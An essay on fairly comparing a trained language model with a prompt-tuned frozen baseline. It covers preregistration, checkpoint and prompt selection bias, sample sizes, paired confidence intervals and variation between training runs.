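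Before training, the team has to specify how it will choose the trained model's settings for the main comparison. It can use the baseline's prompt for both models or run a new search for the trained model with the same budget. The team can also decide in advance what it will claim for different results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, preregistered commitments about its abstract for different ranges of results. The team could agree to claim a useful gain only if the whole confidence interval lies above its smallest gain of interest, and to call the result inconclusive if the interval includes both that figure and zero.

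### Training runs and checkpoints

Two runs with the same data and settings can finish with different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the examples and the replies the model samples. Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO with random rewards improve a model under one seed and harm it under another. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three runs will average 2.5 points above the true mean. The average of the three is unbiased, but its standard error is still 1.7 points, and adding test questions doesn't reduce that.

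The plan should also say which runs the team may discard. The team can restart a run with the same seed if it stopped because a computer failed. A run in which the model's performance collapses belongs in the average, because the collapse is a result of the training method.

Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Suppose the team scores ten checkpoints on 620 evaluation questions and reports the highest score. If all ten have the same true accuracy, near 50%, the reported score will be about 3 points too high when their errors are independent, and about 1.4 points too high when any two checkpoints' scores correlate at 0.8. The starting model has only one version, so its score isn't inflated this way.

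The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of steps and use the last checkpoint, but an earlier one may be better if the model gets worse late in training. A good alternative is to score a checkpoint on the tuning set at regular intervals, such as every 50 steps, and take the best, choosing the earlier one if there is a tie. The plan must name the prompt used for these tests, since the best checkpoint might depend on the prompt. If the team also searches for a better prompt for the trained model, it should choose the checkpoint first, because searching over every pair of checkpoint and prompt would give the trained model a much larger search budget.

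### Who may see the evaluation set, and when

A team can't settle everything before training. The post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* argues that committing to a type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive, and proposes registering in two stages. Researchers register the problem, data, metrics and baselines before training, then the prediction method and training details after training and validation but before they open the test data. This procedure suits a comparison with a frozen baseline, where the team records the chosen checkpoint and its settings in the second stage.

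| Order | Work | Who may open the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate the questions, hash the evaluation file and remove copies of its questions from the training data | A custodian who does no tuning or training |
| 2 | Tune the starting model on the tuning set | Nobody |
| 3 | Freeze the plan and publish its hash | Nobody |
| 4 | Train, choose the checkpoint and do any planned search for the trained model's settings | Nobody |
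| 5 | Record the checkpoint's hash and the trained model's settings | Nobody |
| 6 | Run both models on the evaluation set | The custodian |
| 7 | Do the planned analysis, then any further analysis | The whole team |

The custodian must also withhold the scores until step 7, because scores alone can reveal information about the answers. For example, a person who knows nothing about the subject of a test with 500 yes/no questions could hand in 100 sheets of random guesses and learn only the total score of each. If she reversed every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then took the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets, she would score about 64% on that test and about 50% on any other. Her best original sheet would score about 56% on the same test.

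A team that changes its reward, data or prompt after each look at the evaluation score is doing a milder version of this. Its final score can be too high even if it reports only one result. With public benchmarks, earlier papers have also used the questions to decide which methods are worth trying. A new team can't undo that, but it can record how often it has used the benchmark and prefer questions written after the starting model's release.

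### When to score the baseline

A team can run the final test on the starting model as soon as it freezes the settings. Testing early provides a result in case the provider withdraws the model. It also shows whether the benchmark leaves room for improvement, though the tuning set can show that too. However, the trained model may not be ready for months, and a provider can change how it serves a hosted model in that time. Even when a team runs the model itself, new evaluation software or hardware can move a score by several points, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found.

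The main comparison should score both models together after training, on the same software and machines, with their questions mixed in one job. If the team has the starting model's weights, it only needs to keep them and a copy of the software. If the starting model is hosted, the custodian should run the evaluation set on it twice, once before training and once alongside the trained model, and keep the first score sealed. If the provider withdraws the model before the second run, the sealed score is the only one available, and the report must say that the two models were tested at different times.

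Rerunning a small sample of questions is a weak check for changes made by the provider. Suppose an unchanged model switches between right and wrong on 10% of questions when the test is repeated. With 100 repeated questions, the standard error of the change in score is 3.2 points, so a 4-point drop caused by the provider would look like noise.

### How many questions the test needs

Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and g the gain the team wants to be able to detect. Count a question as +1 if only the trained model is right, −1 if only the starting model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gain, their variance is d − g², and the number of questions needed is about

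n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, so a true gain of size g would produce a significant result four times out of five. If the models disagree on 20% of questions and the team wants to detect a 5-point gain, the trained model alone is right on 12.5% and the starting model alone on 7.5%. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 questions. If each model had a separate set of questions and both scored near 50%, each set would need about 1,560.

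| Smallest gain of interest | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,910 | 5,870 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,730 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

If the two models disagree on 20% of questions, a 500-question benchmark such as MATH-500 can reliably detect a gain of about 5.6 points, and a set of 120 AIME problems (four years' worth) can detect a gain of about 11. One year of AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If the models disagree on six of them, the trained model must be the correct one on all six for the result to be significant (p = 0.03). If it is correct on only five of the six, p is 0.22.

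The disagreement rate, d, is unknown before training. The team can estimate it on the tuning set by comparing the starting model with an earlier or publicly available trained version. Running the starting model twice also shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. Planning for a high d is safer because more disagreement requires more questions. If the team can't get enough questions, it should either raise the smallest gain the test is designed to detect and state the new figure, or describe the test as exploratory. Taking several samples per question reduces sampling noise, but a test with 30 questions still covers only 30 kinds of problem.

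### How to prove the order

A team can show that it didn't change its plan after training began by publishing a hash of the plan beforehand and the plan itself afterwards. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so any reader can hash the published plan and check that the result matches. A hash of the evaluation file also lets the team show later that it removed no questions, without revealing them early. If outsiders might guess the contents of a short file, the team needs to add a line of random characters before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash likely guesses until one matched.

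The hash proves that the plan existed by a given date only if someone else controls the date. Whoever makes a commit can set its timestamp, so readers have to take a date in a private repository on trust. Bhatnagar's plan for comparing image models was a commit of this kind, and he says it was not in a public registry. The Open Science Framework is a public repository that time-stamps a plan and can keep it hidden until the researchers release it. For a small project, emailing the hash to several people outside the team would also work.

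Even a trustworthy date on a plan doesn't show that the plan was written before training began. The plan for *Frontier Lag* has a timestamp from before the manuscript was posted, which shows that it came before publication but not, by itself, that it came before the data. A laboratory could train a model, see the result and then register a plan to suit it. Training logs with outside timestamps make this harder. So does early review, which Carro and colleagues recommend partly because a reviewer may demand changes that can't be made once a study is finished. A laboratory could also register several plans and reveal only the one that worked, so readers should be able to see every plan registered for a project.

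### When the plan has to change

A team often finds a better prompt partway through training. It should try that prompt on the starting model too, even if it found the prompt while working on the trained one. It should also add a dated amendment to the plan and report both the planned comparison and the revised one. Suppose the planned comparison shows a gain of 9 points, and the new prompt raises the starting model's score by 4 points and the trained model's by 1. The revised gain is 6 points, and readers need both figures to see how much of the original gain depended on the prompt.

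An amendment to the plan is much more convincing if the team makes it before anyone has seen the evaluation scores. A prompt found afterwards can still be useful, but a comparison that uses it is exploratory, and confirming it requires new questions. If the frozen parser rejects many correct answers, the team should repair it for both models, rescore the saved replies, and report the revised figure beside the planned one. The revised figure may well deserve to be the main result. The plan can also require someone to read 50 rejected replies from each model whatever the result, so that the team doesn't look for faults only after disappointing scores.

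Bhatnagar's study shows how this works in practice. The trained weights were already public, so he couldn't fix his plan before training and instead fixed it before generating the test images. The plan required some checks of the set-up to succeed first, including reproducing the published scores to within 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the planned test, the two automatic judges disagreed. He then asked people to judge the images, and reported their verdict as exploratory because he had added this step after seeing the result. He published both results, although people saw a smaller gap than the planned test had found. Later checks by people had their own plans, and he discloses that much of the labelling for one part happened after the date set for its analysis.

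### The cost, and a version for small teams

All this takes time and uses up questions that could have gone into tuning. Reuel and colleagues drew their framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and it includes preregistration, holdouts, pilots and baselines. But their own platform has no fields for commitments made before a run. They reasoned that asking evaluators for information that doesn't appear in publications would recreate the barriers that had limited earlier reporting tools, and they leave such commitments to separate preregistration systems.

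The objection is fair for everyday experiments. A team that tries 20 training ideas a week cannot write a plan for each, and most of those ideas will never support a public claim. The objection is much weaker for the few runs that a team intends to publish or use to decide whether to release a model, because these runs usually cost far more than writing a plan. The team also needs the prompt, code and settings to run the evaluation, so much of the work is not extra. Carro and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. Having few questions is a more serious problem on small benchmarks, unless the team can tune on separate questions, such as those from earlier years' papers.

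*Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* (2026) argues that people working alone are especially exposed, because no colleague asks why they switched metrics partway through. Its remedy is to write down what the experiment tests and what would count as a pass, and then seal the document. For a comparison before and after training, a small team could manage with one page and these steps:

- Put the prompt, sampling settings, parser, search log and list of evaluation questions in one repository, and note the commit and the exact starting model.
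- Write one sentence each for the main comparison, the smallest gain of interest, the number of runs and the checkpoint rule.
- Send the hash of that page to someone outside the project before training.
- Run both models on the evaluation set once, side by side, and keep the replies.
- Publish the page with the results and a list of everything that changed.

A researcher working alone has no custodian, but can keep the evaluation file encrypted or use a benchmark's official test questions without reading them. In either case, the researcher can log every run that uses the test data, and should report in the paper if there were six runs instead of one.

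## Comparing the trained model with the frozen baseline

After training and choosing a checkpoint, the team first runs the trained model on the tuning set with the frozen settings. This gives a score to compare later searches against and shows whether the parser works on the new model's replies. The team then searches for better settings for the trained model, still on the tuning set and with the same budget it gave the starting model. It runs both models under both sets of settings on the evaluation set only after this search is finished.

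### Filling the four cells

In the earlier example, prompt A was the best prompt found for the starting model, and prompt B was the best found for the trained model.

| | Prompt A (%) | Prompt B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58 | 50 |
| Trained model | 66 | 69 |

A team that skipped the second search would report only the 8-point gain under prompt A. That can understate the effect of training, because prompt A was chosen for a different model, and the trained model leads by 11 points with its own prompt. An unsuitable prompt can lower the trained model's score by much more than three points, as it did when the fine-tuned Verilog model was tested with prompts that suited general-purpose models.

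Tuning the prompt for only the trained model biases the comparison against the baseline. The gain would have looked like 29 points if measured against the starting model's default score of 40%.

The starting model's score with prompt B also shows whether the baseline search missed a better prompt. Here it is 50%, so prompt A remains the better baseline. If it had been 62%, prompt B would have been the better baseline, and the team would have to report the smaller gain measured against it alongside the planned one.

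The second search should use the same optimiser and the same first prompt as the baseline's search, with prompt A added as a candidate. If it continued from the best prompts of the first search, the trained model would benefit from both search budgets.

Both searches should cover sampling settings and reasoning modes as well as wording. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that beat its base model by 16.7 points with greedy decoding. With thinking mode on, which lets the model reason at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points below the base model, averaged over four seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. This may slightly lower a model's scores on some benchmarks, but it prevents the team from picking the temperature that gives the best score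 on each one.

### A paired interval for the gain

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and calculates how much the result could vary from one draw to another. Because both models answer the same questions, he recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question.

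Let b be the share of questions that only the trained model answers correctly, and c the share that only the starting model does. The gain is b − c, and its standard error on n questions is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

With prompt A, suppose that b is 17% and c is 9%. Both models are right on another 49% of the questions and wrong on the remaining 25%, which gives the scores of 66% and 58%. On 1,000 questions the standard error is √((0.26 − 0.0064) / 1000), or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point gain, from about 4.9 to 11.1 points.

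If the team had treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would have run from 3.8 to 12.2. Pairing the scores by question narrows the interval because the models tend to score low on the same questions. Miller suggests publishing the difference, its standard error, the interval and the correlation between the models' question scores, which is about 0.46 here.

Many papers report only the two scores. For these cases, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, when two models of similar accuracy each answer every question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For a score of 66% on 1,000 questions, that is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1000), or 1.5 percentage points, close to the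 1.6 from the full calculation.

Part of this error comes from random sampling of the replies, and a team can reduce that part by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The team must average the scores for each question before applying the paired method, because counting 1,000 questions with four answers each as 4,000 questions would make the interval too narrow.

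Averaging can help more in a paired comparison, because the difficulty of the questions partly cancels out. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one result per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, not significant at the 5% level. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. But that average covers five checkpoints, so a team that will release only one should instead average repeated answers from that checkpoint.

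Standard errors also need to account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The same problem arises when a team asks each question in several wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. It also cites Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

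### Variation between training runs

The interval from 4.9 to 11.1 describes one trained model. It does not account for variation between training runs, because b and c both come from a single set of trained weights. This is enough for a company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release beats the starting model, but researchers who want to claim that their training method improves models need to repeat the training.

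Variation between runs differs greatly across projects. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, the standard deviation over three runs was about half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed varied more in accuracy than any change to the data or recipe had changed it.

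To include this variation, a team can train R times, score every trained model on the same questions and average the gains. If s is the standard deviation of the gains between runs, an approximate standard error for the average is

√(SE² + s² / R),

where SE is the paired standard error from the questions. Suppose three runs gain 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard error is √(1.6² + 3² / 3), or about 2.4 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of s, so the multiplier should also rise, from 1.96 to about 2.4 by a standard correction (Welch–Satterthwaite). The interval then runs from about 2.4 to 13.6 and is nearly twice as wide as before.

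*CARE* (2026) shows that three runs can be too few to measure the variation between runs. Its three repeat runs all finished with a win rate of exactly 45.0% on 300 prompts, giving a standard deviation of zero, but the main run had finished at 47%.

Verma calculates that a team comparing two training methods would have to train about 16 models with each to detect a 5-point difference four times out of five, if runs vary by 5 points. In a before-and-after comparison, the starting model is fixed, so only one side varies, and the same formula gives about eight runs. Verma also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run in place of the variation between separate runs.

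Few teams can afford eight runs of a large model. A team with one run can still publish the interval for its questions if it limits its claim to the model it tested.

Some published intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of questions. *PolicyLong* (2026), for example, compares two training methods using three pairs of runs with matched seeds, and reports a gain of 1.67 points with an interval from 1.19 to 2.14. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, and whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors.

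### What each pattern of results supports

The examples in this table are invented. Each arrow goes from the starting model's score to the trained model's.

| Pattern | Example (%) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes against the tuned baseline | Default prompt 40 → 60; tuned prompts 58 → 58 | Training made the model easier to use, but prompting alone could match its score |
| The gain survives | Default prompt 40 → 60; tuned prompts 58 → 66 | Training added about 8 points beyond the best prompting found |
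| The gain appears only under the training prompt | Training prompt 58 → 66; other prompts 57 → 57 | Training improved how the model handles that prompt |
| Both models rise equally with tuning | Default prompt 40 → 48; tuned prompts 58 → 66 | Training is worth 8 points either way, and tuning adds 18 to each model |
| The trained model falls under other prompts | Training prompt 58 → 66; other prompts 57 → 50 | Training helped with one prompt and made the model worse for people who use others |

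Real results rarely match a row exactly, so the intervals are needed to tell which patterns remain possible. A gain that is not significant may still be real. Verma reports a trained model at 90.5% and its base model at 89.5% on 200 questions, and recommends describing this as no meaningful gain. He estimates the standard error of the difference at about 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to 7. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) also argues that a method brings no improvement, but it reports the largest improvement each 95% interval allows, which is better. For Verma's result, that would be about 7 points, so a team that cared about a 3-point gain would need more questions.

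To tell whether a gain depends on the prompt, the team has to put an interval around the difference between the gains under two prompts. Finding that the gain is significant under one prompt and not under the other isn't enough. If each gain has a standard error of 1.6 points and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so gains of 8 and 4 points would be compatible with the same underlying gain.

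### Gains that disappear under other prompts

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a four-cell comparison on real data in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*. They used GRPO to train separate versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, for school exams, medical images and documents. They tested the starting and trained models with the prompt template from training, and then with reworded templates that had the same meaning, drawn from a set of up to 15. The scores are averages over three seeds.

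| Test | Training template (%) | Gain | Other templates (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 64.7 → 73.5 | +8.8 | 66.3 → 71.2 | +4.9 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 43.0 → 48.1 | +5.1 | 42.4 → 41.4 | −1.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 66.8 → 69.1 | +2.3 | 67.2 → 66.7 | −0.5 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 68.4 → 70.1 | +1.7 | 69.6 → 65.7 | −3.9 |

Across all seven tests, training raised scores by an average of 2.3 points with the training template and lowered them by 0.6 with the others. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, kept more of its gain, which fell from 2.1 points to 0.5. The starting models' scores changed little between templates on most tests, so the other templates were not simply harder.

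Tang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is zero for both a wrong answer and a right answer in the wrong format. Training uses only one template, so a model that always answers in the training format gets the same reward as one that follows whatever format the prompt specifies. The difference appears only when the prompt changes. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures count wrong answers and unreadable ones together. Reading the rejected replies would show whether the trained model had become worse at the questions or was only still using the training format.

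The study's uncertainties, 0.4 to 0.7 points for each change of template, seem to cover variation between seeds but not the choice of questions. Wang's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty from the choice of questions. MathVista has 1,000 questions, so the interval around −3.9 runs from about −7 to −1, and the trained model is probably worse there with other templates. On PathVQA, with 6,761 questions, the interval is about −2.2 to 0.2, so the gain disappears but the model may not be worse than before. The surviving gain on VQA-RAD is less certain than it looks, because with 451 questions the interval runs from about 0.5 to 9 points.

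Even that gain disappeared in a broader test, which also altered images, added distracting sentences and switched between multiple-choice and open questions. The trained model scored 61.4% on the altered version of VQA-RAD, while the starting model scored 66.1%. Tang and colleagues caution that some of these alterations may have changed a question's difficulty or even its right answer.

Training on five templates instead of one made the PathVQA gain smaller but more consistent across templates, at 2.8 points with the training template and 0.8 with the others. The paper's method, which also separates format errors from wrong answers in the reward and trains against perturbed prompts, gained about 6 points in both cases. The ablation did not establish that either addition was necessary once training used several templates.

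The study did not include a search for the starting model's best prompt, so it cannot show how much of the VQA-RAD gain a tuned baseline would have matched. It does show that comparing the models only under the training template can give the wrong sign for the effect of training when people write their own prompts.

### When training only equals a good prompt

A trained model that scores no higher than the tuned baseline may still be worth having. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the L1 models, which developers had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, were no more accurate than that starting model. But the developers trained them to give shorter answers, so matching the baseline's accuracy with fewer tokens would be a success, which an accuracy table alone cannot show.

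A tuned prompt has running costs that training can remove. If the prompt contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples, a million requests add two billion input tokens, although storing the processed prompt for reuse makes them cheaper. Developers may also have to search for a new prompt for each new task, whereas a plain request might be enough for a trained model. However, a developer can edit a prompt in minutes and undo a bad change.

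Teams need to measure sensitivity to prompt wording separately. A team could write 20 ordinary prompts before training and compare the two models' average and lowest scores across them. Suppose both models reach 66% with their best prompts, but the starting model averages 52% over the 20 and the trained model 64%. Most users would then get better answers from the trained model. Teams should test for this benefit, because Tang and colleagues' results show that training can also have the opposite effect.

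Benefits like these can be easier to establish than a gain in accuracy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied widely between the three seeds, but every run reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

Saying that the trained model "equals" the baseline also requires an interval. If both score 66% on 1,000 questions and each is right alone on 13% of them, the interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to 3.2 points. The team can say that the models are within about 3 points of each other. Whether that is close enough should depend on a margin the team set in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its equivalence bounds. The result could then read:

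> The trained model and the tuned baseline both scored 66% on 1,000 evaluation questions (95% paired interval for the difference −3.2 to 3.2 points). The trained model used a 40-token prompt, while the baseline used a 2,000-token one. We do not claim that training improved accuracy beyond what prompting can achieve.

For prompts A and B, the main result is the 11-point gain with each model using its own prompt. If only the trained model is right on 20% of the questions and only the starting model on 9%, the paired interval is 7.7 to 14.3. A complete report of that gain fits in two sentences:

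We chose the best of 200 prompts for each model, using 40,000 model calls, 1,000 labelled tuning questions and four hours of human work per model. We froze the baseline before training. On 1,000 separate questions, the trained model scored 69% and the starting model 58%, a gain of 11 points (95% paired interval 7.7 to 14.3). The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, because we did only one run.
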